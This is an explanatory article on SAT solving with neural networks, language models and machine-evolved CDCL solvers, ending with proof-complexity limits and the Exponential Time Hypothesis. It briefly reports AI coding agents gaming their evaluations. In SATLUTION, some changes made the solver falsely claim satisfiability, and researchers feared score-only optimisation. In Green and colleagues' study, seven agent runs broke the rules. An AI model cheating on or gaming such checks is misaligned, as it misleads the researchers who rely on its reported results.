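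which is true if a, b and c are all true. In both formulas, every clause has two literals and every literal occurs in two clauses. NeuroSAT starts with the same list of numbers at every literal node and the same list at every clause node. In the first round, every clause node therefore receives the same total and every literal node receives the same total, so the lists stay identical within each kind of node. This repeats in every later round, and the numbers are the same for both formulas. NeuroSAT must give both the same answer, whatever its weights and however many rounds it runs.

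NeuroSAT gets one of the two formulas wrong, although both are 2-SAT formulas that an ordinary program solves almost instantly. Starting with random lists would break the symmetry. Random formulas rarely have this much symmetry, so the flaw barely affects the test scores, but it means that NeuroSAT cannot decide SAT.

### Why tests use about 4.27 clauses per variable

Many tests use random 3-SAT formulas, in which each clause contains three variables chosen at random, each negated with probability one half. Such a formula is almost always satisfiable when it has few clauses and almost always unsatisfiable when it has many. As the number of variables grows, the change becomes more sudden and concentrates near 4.267 clauses per variable, or about 1,280 clauses for 300 variables.

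The average number of satisfying assignments gives an upper limit for this threshold. A fixed assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2^n × (7/8)^m satisfying assignments on average. This number falls below 1 at about 5.19 clauses per variable, and beyond that ratio almost all large formulas are unsatisfiable. The true threshold is lower because formulas with many satisfying assignments raise the average. With 300 variables and 1,280 clauses, the average is still about 2^53, yet about half the formulas have no satisfying assignment.

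Formulas near the threshold are also the hardest for exact solvers. Formulas well below it have many satisfying assignments, so a solver soon finds one, while those well above it soon lead to contradictions. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) shows that, for formulas with 75 variables, the median number of choices MiniSat makes peaks near the threshold.

Testing at the threshold also removes a shortcut. A network that always answers "satisfiable" is nearly always right at 3.5 clauses per variable, but it is right only half the time at the threshold, where counting clauses doesn't help either.

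The figure of 4.267 applies to large formulas. According to a correction that researchers use for smaller ones, a random formula with 10 variables has an even chance of being satisfiable at about 55 clauses, or 5.5 per variable. "Hard" here means harder than other random formulas of the same size. A modern solver solves a threshold formula with 100 variables in a fraction of a second.

### What graph networks learn

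*G4SATBench* (Li, Guo and Si, 2023) compared NeuroSAT with several other graph networks on seven kinds of formulas. For formulas with 10 to 40 variables, retrained versions of NeuroSAT gave the right yes/no answer about 96 percent of the time on both one-literal pairs and random 3-SAT at the threshold. For formulas with 40 to 200 variables, accuracy fell to 78 percent on the pairs and 85 percent on 3-SAT. These figures combine satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas.

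Finding satisfying assignments was harder. The table gives Li and colleagues' results for satisfiable formulas with 40 to 200 variables. Sparrow is a local search program that starts with a random assignment and changes one variable at a time, and CaDiCaL is an exact solver.

| Method | One-literal pairs solved | Random 3-SAT solved | Seconds per formula (pairs, 3-SAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT, 32 rounds | 37% | 41% | 0.008, 0.006 |
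| Sparrow, at most 32 changes | 2% | 2% | 0.008, 0.007 |
| Sparrow, no limit | 100% | 100% | 0.013, 0.013 |
| CaDiCaL, no limit | 100% | 100% | 0.014, 0.043 |

NeuroSAT solves far more problems in 32 rounds than Sparrow does in 32 changes, but each NeuroSAT round can change many variables at once. Given a few more milliseconds, both classical programs solve every problem. NeuroSAT's times are also averages over large batches run on a graphics processor.

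To find out how the networks search, Li and colleagues extracted an assignment after every round. At first the networks changed many variables, and the number of violated clauses fell quickly. Later they changed few variables or none, and often stayed at an assignment that still violated some clauses. This resembles greedy local search, which always makes the change that leaves the fewest violated clauses. Even a NeuroSAT trained only to answer yes or no behaved this way. Random starting values, which would break ties like the one between the two 2-SAT formulas, made little difference to the scores.

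Li and colleagues found no sign that the networks had learned CDCL, the method of exact solvers, which records a new clause after each contradiction to avoid repeating the mistake. They added up to 1,000 such clauses to each formula, which makes the formulas very easy for a backtracking search. Networks trained on the enlarged formulas gave almost perfect yes/no answers, but networks trained on ordinary formulas could not make full use of the extra clauses. This fits NeuroSAT's difficulty with unsatisfiable formulas, because local search can find a satisfying assignment but cannot prove that none exists.

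Newer networks still use these formulas. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) describes a graph network trained on formulas with 40 to 200 variables and tested on larger ones with up to 400. The network has to output an assignment, and all the formulas are satisfiable, so even a perfect score would not show how it behaves on unsatisfiable ones.

### A dispute over a greedy algorithm

Comparison with a classical baseline can change how we interpret a score, as a dispute about independent sets showed. An independent set is a set of nodes in a graph with no edge between any two, and finding the largest one is NP-hard. To turn a 3-SAT formula into this problem, we make a node for every literal in every clause and join two nodes when they belong to the same clause or contradict each other. A formula with m clauses is satisfiable exactly when this graph has an independent set of m nodes. As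 with Max-SAT, a nearly optimal answer doesn't settle whether the formula is satisfiable.

*Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks* (2021) presented a graph network that searches for large independent sets by minimising a score that penalises each edge inside the set. The network matched or outperformed a traditional approximation algorithm on random graphs with up to a few hundred nodes, where every node has the same number of neighbours. The paper reported that the method scales to millions of variables.

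Maria Chiara Angelini and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi responded with *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (2022). They ran a simple algorithm that repeatedly picks a node with few remaining neighbours and deletes those neighbours. Its running time is almost proportional to the size of the graph. On the same kind of random graph, it found much larger independent sets than the network did, in much less time.

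The network's designers objected in *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (Schuetz and Brubaker, 2023) that their critics had picked an unrepresentative problem. Large graphs of this type are sparse, and greedy algorithms do well on sparse graphs. They said their networks could outperform greedy algorithms on graph colouring, especially on dense graphs. Their point about greedy algorithms in general is fair, but it doesn't justify the original comparison, which also used sparse graphs.

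There is also a theoretical reason to expect graph networks to perform poorly. *Unrealized Expectations* (2025) recounts proofs that on random regular graphs, an algorithm that decides whether to include each node by looking only a fixed distance from it finds independent sets at most about half as large as the largest. A graph network with a fixed number of rounds is an algorithm of this kind, because information travels only one step per round. If the number of rounds grows with the graph, the proofs no longer apply directly.

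Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a broader set of hard random problems in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, and found that classical algorithms still outperform graph networks. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent assessment of the dispute, but it answers the complaint that they had tested only one problem.

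### Language models without tools

A language model reads the formula as text, without a built-in graph of literals and clauses, and can write out a search before answering. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, tested language models on random 3-SAT formulas with at most 10 variables and 110 clauses. They gave the models either the clauses or a puzzle about ordering food, in which each clause is a person who likes some dishes and dislikes others. The models could write 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, and DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, could use up to 32,000 for its reasoning.

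When the models had to find a satisfying assignment or report that none exists, most did well far from the threshold, but their accuracy fell to about 10 percent in the hard region. R1 was more accurate in the hard region than the other models were in the easy ones. The other models also struggled to recognise unsatisfiable formulas. They did better on formulas with many satisfying assignments, as one would expect if they were partly guessing, while R1 did about equally well regardless of the number of solutions.

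R1's text showed a recognisable search, with guesses, deductions and backtracking, but it also contained bookkeeping errors. In one case R1 processed only 47 of 48 clauses, and in another it treated a variable as set after backtracking had cleared it. Sometimes it stopped with branches unexplored and called a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. It also called an unsatisfiable food puzzle satisfiable.

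These failures are not evidence that SAT needs large networks. Ten variables have only 1,024 assignments, and Pan and colleagues had already compiled a small transformer that made no mistakes on their test formulas with up to 20 variables. Weights that solve such formulas therefore exist, but training had not given the tested models a reliable search method. MiniSat, which supplied the right answers, easily solves formulas of this size.

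In *SATBench*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned 2,100 formulas into short stories, such as one about which musicians play which kinds of music. The formulas have 4 to 50 clauses, with an average of 21 clauses and 36 variables. They aren't random 3-SAT formulas, and some clauses have only one or two literals. An exact solver determined whether each formula was satisfiable. The models had to answer without tools or solved examples.

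OpenAI's o4-mini had the best overall accuracy, 89.4 percent. On the hardest group, with 31 to 50 clauses, it was wrong on 9 percent of the satisfiable puzzles and 35 percent of the unsatisfiable ones. R1 was wrong more often on the satisfiable puzzles (29 percent) than on the unsatisfiable ones (16 percent). GPT-4o usually answered "satisfiable" in this group, so it was wrong on 81 percent of the unsatisfiable puzzles, and its accuracy for the group was exactly 50 percent.

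A correct yes sometimes came without a correct assignment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly labelled 83 percent of the satisfiable puzzles but gave valid reasoning for only 46 percent. GPT-4o judged the reasoning, and people who checked a sample of its judgements found 93 percent of them correct.

Both 2025 studies tested models that are now well out of date. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas, with MiniSat as the reference. They found that ordinary accuracy overstated the models' ability, because many of them labeled almost every formula satisfiable. So they used pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both right. On this measure, a model that always answers "satisfiable" scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25 percent on average.

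By this measure, the models had very limited ability on 3-SAT, particularly above 25 variables. GPT-5 did well on small formulas but got worse as they grew. But on 2-SAT, GPT-5 and several other reasoning models scored very high even with more than 50 variables. This is consistent with 2-SAT being in P, but it doesn't show that NP-hardness caused the failures on 3-SAT. An exact search is still easy at 25 variables, so a model that could carry it out without mistakes would not have failed there.

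*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) tested more directly whether language models fail on the same formulas that are hard for exact solvers. Each formula is built from a graph, with one variable per edge and a constraint at each node that either an odd or an even number of its edges be true. Each true edge is counted at two nodes, so the counts must add up to an even number. Verma chose constraints that require an odd sum, which makes the formulas unsatisfiable. Their unsatisfiability has a short resolution proof if the graph is a ladder, but every resolution proof is exponentially long if the graph is random and highly connected. On formulas with about 60 variables, the exact solver Glucose typically ran into 117 contradictions for the ladders and 5,550 for the highly connected graphs.

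The language models did not follow this order. On smaller versions of these formulas, Llama 3.3 was right on 38 percent of the ladders and 18 percent of the highly connected graphs, while Llama 4 was right on 22 and 53 percent. The easiest unsatisfiable formulas for Glucose were random ones with six clauses per variable. On these, Llama 3.3 was wrong 73 percent of the time, Mistral Large 3 was wrong 98 percent, and Llama 4 was wrong every time. Verma counted a missing verdict as an error, which mostly affected Mistral's results. A reasoning model he tested separately did not abstain on 28 of the random unsatisfiable formulas, and it used up its limit of 16,384 tokens on all of them.

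Verma also tested Llama 3.3 on five formulas stating that a number of pigeons can each have their own hole when there is one fewer hole than pigeons. Llama 3.3 correctly called all five unsatisfiable, but when Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, it was right on only 7 percent of the resulting copies. It had evidently been reacting to how the formulas were written, so its score on the originals is weak evidence of an ability to decide SAT. NeuroSAT's design prevents it from making this kind of error.

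Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the 2026 scores may already understate what language models can do. A model that wrote out an exact search without mistakes could handle much larger formulas before failing.

### Language models with a solver

Hazra and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo translate the food puzzles into formulas, then ran MiniSat, an exact solver, on them. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent, including in the hard region. The puzzles follow a fixed template, so a simple program could also have translated them.

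*SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) trains language models to work this way on the SATBench puzzles. The model writes a program that calls a solver, reads the output, and can correct the program before answering. During training, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses slightly more than one point, so guessing scores worse on average than "I don't know". The model earns another point if its formula is logically equivalent to the one behind the puzzle. Sun and Meel report that the training substantially improves the models' results.

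The extra point matters because a model that mistranslates a condition gets a correct answer about the wrong formula. Checking the translation also takes a solver, since two formulas are equivalent exactly when no assignment satisfies one and violates the other. Sun and Meel use Z3, an exact solver, for this check during training.

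## Machine learning inside exact SAT solvers

A trained model can also work inside an exact solver, making some of the choices that affect only the running time. A bad prediction can then slow the solver down but cannot cause a wrong answer. However, no one can guarantee that the solver will finish in polynomial time, so it is not a polynomial-size network that decides SAT. For the larger question, it matters whether better choices could reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial.

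### Backtracking and learned clauses

Most exact solvers descend from DPLL, the backtracking search that Pan and colleagues' transformer writes out. After each guess, DPLL uses unit propagation to infer further values. If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining one must be true.

Modern solvers add conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which dates from the 1990s. Suppose a large formula contains these four clauses, among others:

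(not x1 or not x3 or x4), (not x1 or not x4 or x5), (not x4 or x6) and (not x5 or not x6).

The solver guesses that x1 is true, then x2, then x3. After the third guess, the first clause forces x4 to be true, the second forces x5, and the third forces x6. Every literal in the fourth clause is now false, which is a conflict.

DPLL would change x3 to false and carry on. CDCL first traces the conflict back to its causes, starting from the violated clause (not x5 or not x6). The variable x6 got its value from (not x4 or x6), and combining the two clauses gives (not x4 or not x5). Next, x5 got its value from (not x1 or not x4 or x5), and combining again gives (not x1 or not x4). The solver stops there because x4 is now the only variable in the clause that got its value after the latest guess. It then adds the clause to the formula. Each combination is a resolution step, which derives (A or B) from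 (A or x) and (B or not x). The new clause therefore follows from the original formula, so adding it cannot change the answer.

Neither x2 nor x3 occurs in the new clause, so the solver undoes both guesses and returns to the point where it had set only x1. The new clause now makes x4 false, and the first clause then makes x3 false. DPLL doesn't record such clauses, so it would reach the same contradiction again after changing x2. With 20 irrelevant guesses between x1 and x3, DPLL could reach that contradiction 2^20 times, or about a million, while CDCL reaches it once.

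A CDCL solver must choose which variable to guess next, which value to try first, when to restart, and which learned clauses to delete. The classic rule for choosing variables, VSIDS, raises a variable's score whenever it takes part in a conflict and lowers all scores over time. None of this guarantees a good worst-case running time, but CDCL is hard to beat in practice. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow predicts that the subexponential algorithm of October 2026 will never beat CDCL in practice.

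### Why huge industrial formulas are often easy

A formula's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) note in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* that modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables and clauses. Yet Tönshoff and Grohe (2025) report in *Learning from Algorithm Feedback* that the CDCL solver Glucose needed half an hour on average for unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas with only 400 variables.

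Part of the explanation is that many variables in an industrial formula depend on a few others. A formula about a chip may have a variable for each of a million wires, but once the solver has set the 100 inputs, unit propagation computes the rest. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman looked for such small sets, which they called backdoors, and in 2003 they reported a planning formula with 6,783 variables and a backdoor of only 12. Twelve variables have 4,096 settings, and once a solver tries the right one, it can finish the formula quickly.

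Other theorems concern the structure of a formula. If a few variables separate it into two parts, one can solve the parts independently for each setting of those variables and then combine the results. Treewidth measures how many variables such cuts need when one keeps dividing the formula. Wietheger (2026) recalls in *Solving SAT via Treewidth Backdoors in Linear Time* that SAT takes linear time on formulas whose treewidth is below a fixed bound. A formula with large treewidth may still have a backdoor whose variables, once set, leave a formula of small treewidth. Finding the backdoor is hard in general, and until recently the fast methods covered only sparse formulas. Wietheger extends them to some dense ones.

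But CDCL solvers don't compute treewidth or search for backdoors, and many formulas they solve have neither small treewidth nor a known small backdoor. The variables in industrial formulas also tend to form communities, with many clauses connecting variables in the same community and few connecting different ones. Strong community structure correlates with short running times, but formulas that have it can still be hard. So the theory identifies several kinds of easy formula without explaining why CDCL does so well on the formulas that arise in practice. A learned model might still pick up regularities that nobody has identified.

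### Choosing a solver, and scoring variables during the run

Different solvers suit different formulas. Green and colleagues point out that a hypothetical selector that always picked the fastest available solver would have outperformed the winner of every SAT Competition so far. SATzilla, which Lin Xu, Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown developed from the 2000s onwards, is designed to approximate this selector. It measures simple properties of a formula, such as the number of clauses per variable, and predicts which solver will do best. It is trained on the recorded running times of every solver on a set of past formulas. In the 2012 version, a collection of decision trees for each pair of solvers predicts by vote which would be faster, and training gives more weight to formulas where the wrong choice wastes more time.

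At the 2012 SAT Challenge, SATzilla solved 531 of 600 industrial formulas within 15 minutes each. Lingeling, a single solver that the organisers ran for comparison, solved 488, and a perfect selector among the competing solvers would have solved 568. Even a perfect selector can't solve a formula that none of its available solvers can solve.

The learning-rate heuristic of 2016, by Jia Hui Liang, Vijay Ganesh and colleagues, needs no training before the run. It treats each variable as a slot machine whose unknown payout is the variable's share in producing new clauses. Suppose a variable keeps its value while the solver learns 20 clauses, and takes part in producing five of them. Its payout is 5/20, or 0.25. The solver then moves the variable's score part of the way towards the payout. If the old score was 0.10 and the step is 0.4, the new score is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.16. The solver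 next guesses a value for the variable with the highest score.

Liang and colleagues tested the rule on 1,975 formulas from the competitions of 2009 to 2014, and it was faster than VSIDS. MapleCOMSPS, a solver that uses both rules, won the main track in 2016. The reward measures clause production, which is only a stand-in for progress, because a variable can help produce many clauses that are of no use later.

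### Graph networks that guide the search

A graph network can process the whole formula before the search begins, but it is slow compared with a classical rule. A typical network run takes a tenth of a second in Tönshoff and Grohe's tests. In that time, Glucose makes about 5,000 guesses on random formulas with 300 variables. Running the network before every guess would take far more time than it could save, so newer designs run it rarely.

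Daniel Selsam, who led the work on NeuroSAT, and Nikolaj Bjørner built NeuroCore in 2019. They trained a simplified NeuroSAT to predict which variables belong to an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the clauses that is already contradictory. The solver periodically replaces its VSIDS scores with the network's predictions. On formulas from the 2018 competition, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, the solvers MiniSat and Glucose solved 10 and 11 percent more with NeuroCore than without it. With a network trained on scheduling problems, Glucose solved 20 percent more formulas of that kind.

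NeuroBack, which Wenxi Wang and colleagues published in 2024, runs its network only once. The network is trained to predict the backbone of a satisfiable formula, which is the set of literals that are true in every satisfying assignment. The solver Kissat uses these predictions to decide which value to try first for each variable. With them, Kissat solved 5.2 percent more formulas from the 2022 competition and 7.4 percent more from the 2023 competition.

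Researchers choose cores and backbones as training targets by guessing what a solver needs to know, and these targets don't suit every formula. In graph colouring, the colours can always be swapped, so no literal is true in every solution and the backbone is empty. In Tönshoff and Grohe's unsatisfiable random formulas, the core nearly always contained every variable. They therefore used the solver's effort directly as the training signal for their network.

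For each variable, the network outputs a weight and a preferred value. The solver multiplies its own score for the variable by the weight, so its original rule still influences its choices. In each training round, the program takes 100 formulas, draws 40 random sets of weights and values for each, and runs the solver once with each set. It then makes the settings that needed fewer guesses more likely. Training takes 2,000 rounds, or 8 million solver runs, which is practical only because each training formula takes a fraction of a second. Tönshoff and Grohe trained a separate network for each solver and each kind of formula, then tested it on larger formulas.

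The table gives their averages for Glucose on unsatisfiable formulas. The times include running the network.

| Test formulas | Guesses, Glucose alone | Guesses, with network | Seconds, alone | Seconds, with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT, 300 variables | 725,812 | 508,676 | 15 | 8 |
| Random 3-SAT, 350 variables | 3,628,268 | 3,136,552 | 132 | 83 |
| Random 3-SAT, 400 variables | 22,130,692 | 20,808,043 | 1,896 | 1,113 |
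| 3-colouring, 400 nodes | 70,692 | 34,920 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 3-colouring, 500 nodes | 460,881 | 363,278 | 17 | 12 |
| 3-colouring, 600 nodes | 3,092,344 | 2,811,133 | 194 | 155 |

The network saves time in every row, but the share of guesses it saves shrinks as the formulas grow. For random 3-SAT it falls from 30 percent to 14 and then 6, and for colouring from 51 percent to 21 and then 9. From 300 to 400 variables, the number of guesses grows about 30-fold without the network and about 41-fold with it. On the largest random formulas, most of the time saved came from each guess taking less time, because the number of guesses hardly fell. The results cover only three sizes, all larger than the training formulas, and retraining on larger ones might restore some of the advantage. But these results give no evidence that the network slows the exponential growth.

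Results were better on formulas that encode an attack on the Hitag2 cipher. The average time on the hardest test set fell from 162 to 65 seconds for Glucose and from 467 to 169 seconds for March, a solver that looks further ahead before each guess. The network did not speed up March on unsatisfiable random formulas, where March is already very strong. At 400 variables, the average time was 27.5 seconds with or without the network.

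Tönshoff and Grohe also compared the weights that networks had learned with each of the two solvers. The weights correlated strongly, so the networks had probably found properties of the formulas rather than quirks of one solver. For colouring and cipher formulas, the variables with high weights mostly belonged to unsatisfiable cores, although the training used no information about cores. The network has the same limitation as NeuroSAT on symmetric formulas, but here it only means that two variables the network can't distinguish get the same weight.

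### Language models that rewrite the solver

A language model can instead change the solver's code, and the solver then runs without the model. According to Green and colleagues, AutoSAT and AutoModSAT start from a simplified CDCL program and let the model change at most nine of its heuristics. AE-Kissat-MAB, which won the main track of the 2025 SAT Competition, also came partly from a language model. It solved 327 of 400 formulas and the runner-up solved 321, according to the official results (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*).

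*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system that changes whole programs of tens of thousands of lines. It began with five solvers from the 2024 competition, including Kissat, which won all three gold medals in that year's main track (University of Freiburg, *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*). One Claude model plans a change and another writes the code. The new version must compile and give correct answers on 115 easy formulas. It then runs on a larger set with known answers, where a program checks every satisfying assignment and a separate checker verifies every proof of unsatisfiability. A version that passes runs on all 400 formulas of the 2024 competition, which takes about an hour on 800 processors. The models use the results to plan the next change.

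The run went through 70 cycles, in which 11 versions crashed on some formulas, four failed the checks, and nine became much slower. Written rules from the researchers guided the models. In an earlier trial without these rules, seven of 20 cycles failed and eight made the solver significantly worse. Some changes made the solver stop early and report that a formula was satisfiable without confirming it, but the checks caught these errors.

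Yu and colleagues then ran their solvers on the 2025 formulas, which the system had never used. The three best solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 400. On the same machines, AE-Kissat-MAB solved 334 and the runner-up 331. Yu and colleagues present this as a victory over human-designed solvers, though a language model had helped with AE-Kissat-MAB too.

SATLUTION is not in the official 2025 ranking, so this is the developers' own comparison. Their hardware alone raised AE-Kissat-MAB's count from 327 to 334, so a lead of 13 is respectable but not huge. The process also produces dozens of versions, and picking the best three by their scores on the test formulas would make those scores somewhat too high.

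Tuning to the benchmark can happen in subtler ways. The competition scores solvers by PAR-2, the average running time with each unsolved formula counted as twice the time limit. Yu and colleagues withheld this score from the models for the first 33 cycles because they worried that the models would find strange optimisations that improved only the score. During those cycles, the models received mainly the number of solved formulas and improved the solver on unsatisfiable ones. After receiving PAR-2, they turned to satisfiable formulas, where speeding up the solver improves the score slightly more. The yearly competition offers some protection, because 184 of the 400 formulas in 2025 were new submissions and another 116 were older submissions not used in any previous competition. But new formulas often come from the same applications as old ones, so even a test on new formulas mainly measures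 progress on the kinds of problem people tend to submit.

### The competition of 2026 and a solver for every family

The 2026 SAT Competition gave AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers their own sub-tracks. Under the rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, these solvers compete for separate awards and cannot win the regular ones. Every solver in the main track must supply a certificate for each answer.

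The regular winner of the main track, satsuma-iter+kissat, solved 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds each, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) by SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe. The group's own solver, Mallob, won the parallel track by solving 300 formulas within 1,000 seconds each on 32 processor cores. With 800 cores and 200 seconds each, it solved 301, so five times as much computation solved one more formula, though it gave answers sooner. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026) state in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* that no AI had tuned the code or written any of it autonomously.

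A team from Huawei and the Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the parallel AI award for satisfiable formulas. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026) that an AI-tuned solver had to outperform the best solver made without AI to receive an award.

Green and colleagues had a coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a separate solver for each of 189 families of formulas from more than 20 years of competitions, instead of one solver for everything. The agent saw 80 percent of a family's formulas, and the researchers tested the solver on the rest. A run cost $37 on average and took an hour and a half. The resulting solvers beat the best of four recent competition winners on 64 percent of the families. The average speed-up was 12-fold, or 5-fold when the time for checking the proofs is included. An earlier, general-purpose solver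 that combined over a hundred such specialized solvers won the 2026 competition's SAT track, presumably among the AI-generated entries.

The agents recognised what a formula was about, such as a graph or a circuit, and used a known method for that kind of problem rather than inventing a new algorithm. This makes the solvers fast but narrow. In one family of colouring problems, the test set happened to include a formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, unlike any in the training set. Because of that formula, the specialised solver scored 10,000 times worse than the ordinary solvers, though it was faster than they were on the rest. Across all the families, scores on the training and test formulas were nearly the same, so overfitting was rare. Green and colleagues audited the agents' runs for cheating, found seven that broke the rules, and repeated them.

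Checking the answers makes it safe to use code that nobody has read. When the researchers tried the specialists on other families, one of them dropped minus signs from very long clauses, which turned negated variables into plain ones. The checker rejected its answer. Checking proofs can also be the bottleneck. On one family, a specialist was 917 times faster than the ordinary solvers without checking but almost four times slower with it, because its proofs took much longer to check than to write.

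A collection of specialists resembles the advice in the definition of P/poly, except that each specialist handles a family of formulas rather than an input length. The collection doesn't cover formulas outside those families, and a specialist usually returns no answer for them.

### Pigeons and holes

Haken's theorem on resolution proofs limits plain CDCL as well as DPLL. Each learned clause comes from a few resolution steps, so when the solver reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, its run contains a resolution proof at most about as long as the run. Training a branching rule can change which proof the solver finds, but it can't remove this limit.

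Haken's formulas encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons each have one of n holes and that no two pigeons share a hole. With pigeons a, b and c and holes 1 and 2, let a1 mean that pigeon a is in hole 1. Three clauses give every pigeon a hole: (a1 or a2), (b1 or b2) and (c1 or c2). Three more keep pigeons from sharing hole 1: (not a1 or not b1), (not a1 or not c1) and (not b1 or not c1). Another three do the same for hole 2.

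CDCL might first guess a1. Pigeons b and c then can't use hole 1, so both go into hole 2, which is a conflict. Tracing the conflict back takes four resolution steps and yields the clause (not a1). Pigeon a must then be in hole 2, so b and c must both go into hole 1. This is also a conflict, and the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. The whole proof takes ten resolution steps.

With n holes, the formula has n(n + 1) variables and about n³/2 clauses, but Haken proved that its shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with n. A later proof by Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi gives a lower bound of about 2^(n/20) clauses for large n, which is about 2^100 for 2,000 holes. In practice, plain CDCL solvers struggle with about a dozen holes.

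Beame and Pitassi consider only the assignments that fill every hole with one pigeon and leave a single pigeon out. Under these assignments, "pigeon a is not in hole 1" means the same as "some other pigeon is in hole 1", so they can rewrite every clause without negations. For each clause in the proof, they count the pigeons whose omission can make it false. This count is at most one for a clause of the original formula and n + 1 for the contradiction at the end. A clause derived by resolution has a count no larger than the sum of the counts of the two clauses it came from, so some clause in the proof must have a count between one third and two thirds of the pigeons.

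That clause must be very long. Suppose some assignment that leaves out pigeon a makes it false, but no assignment that leaves out pigeon b does. Giving b's hole to a in the first assignment then makes the clause true, so the clause must include the combination of a and that hole. Counting all such pairs of pigeons shows that the clause includes at least about two ninths of all combinations of pigeon and hole.

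Suppose the proof had only a few long clauses, meaning clauses that contain at least a tenth of all pigeon-hole combinations. Then some combination occurs in at least a tenth of these clauses. If we fix that pigeon in that hole, those clauses become true and drop out, leaving a proof for one pigeon and one hole fewer. After enough repetitions, no long clause would be left, but a proof for the remaining pigeons would still need one. This contradiction means the original proof must have had exponentially many long clauses.

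People can see that the pigeons don't fit by counting them. Resolution handles one clause at a time and cannot express a total. Cutting planes, a stronger proof system, uses inequalities on sums of variables that are each 0 or 1. For hole 1, the three clauses that forbid sharing become a1 + b1 ≤ 1, a1 + c1 ≤ 1 and b1 + c1 ≤ 1. Adding them gives 2(a1 + b1 + c1) ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 and rounding down, which is sound because the variables are whole numbers, gives a1 + b1 + c1 ≤ 1. The same holds for hole 2, so at most two pigeons have a hole, but the other clauses require at least three. For n holes, the proof has polynomial length.

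Cook showed in 1976 that extended resolution can also refute the pigeonhole formulas in polynomially many steps. It introduces new variables as names for combinations of old ones and uses them to reduce n + 1 pigeons to n, then to n − 1, and so on. Symmetry breaking instead relies on the holes being interchangeable, which lets a solver assume that the first pigeon is in hole 1. Resolution cannot derive this assumption from the clauses.

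Solvers have begun to use such methods. The solver satsuma-iter+kissat breaks symmetries, as does Schreiber and colleagues' Mallob, which also uses Gaussian elimination to solve systems of parity constraints that can take CDCL exponential time. One of Green and colleagues' machine-written specialised solvers recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and refutes them by counting, much as cutting planes does for pigeonhole formulas. Haken's theorem therefore limits what learning can do for a fixed method of proof, but a model that changes the method can avoid that limit.

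If a formula has a short resolution proof, a good branching rule could in principle lead CDCL to one, provided the solver restarts often enough. But Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that it is NP-hard to tell formulas with short resolution proofs from formulas with only exponentially long ones. If networks of polynomial size could guide CDCL to a proof not much longer than the shortest one on every unsatisfiable formula, running the solver for polynomial time would tell the two kinds apart, and SAT would be in P/poly.

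## How fast SAT can be solved: the Exponential Time Hypothesis from 1999 to its refutation

Haken's theorem limits only solvers that reason by resolution. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit on every algorithm. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that for some constant c above zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables in 2^(cn) steps. ETH is much stronger than P ≠ NP, which would still hold if the best algorithm took 2^√n steps. For 10,000 variables, 2^√n is 2^100 steps, while ETH with c = 0.3 would require more than 2^3,000.

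The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which implies ETH, states that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. Under SETH, the running time of the best possible algorithm approaches that of exhaustive search as clauses get longer.

### Smaller exponents, 1985 to 2026

Researchers extrapolated both hypotheses from the algorithms they had found. John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes one of the first algorithms to beat exhaustive search on 3-SAT, which Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published in 1985. It takes about 1.618^n steps, where the base is the golden ratio.

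A simple search picks a clause (a or b or c) and tries three cases: a is true, a is false and b is true, or both are false and c is true. These leave n − 1, n − 2 and n − 3 of the n variables unassigned, so the number of steps satisfies T(n) = T(n−1) + T(n−2) + T(n−3), which grows like 1.839^n. Monien and Speckenmeyer noticed that if the values chosen so far satisfy every clause containing the assigned variables, the search can keep them permanently. Otherwise, the values have shortened some clause to at most two literals, and splitting on that clause leaves only two cases. The recurrence becomes T(n) = T(n−1) + T(n−2), the same as for the Fibonacci numbers, which grows like 1.618^n, where 1.618 is approximately the golden ratio.

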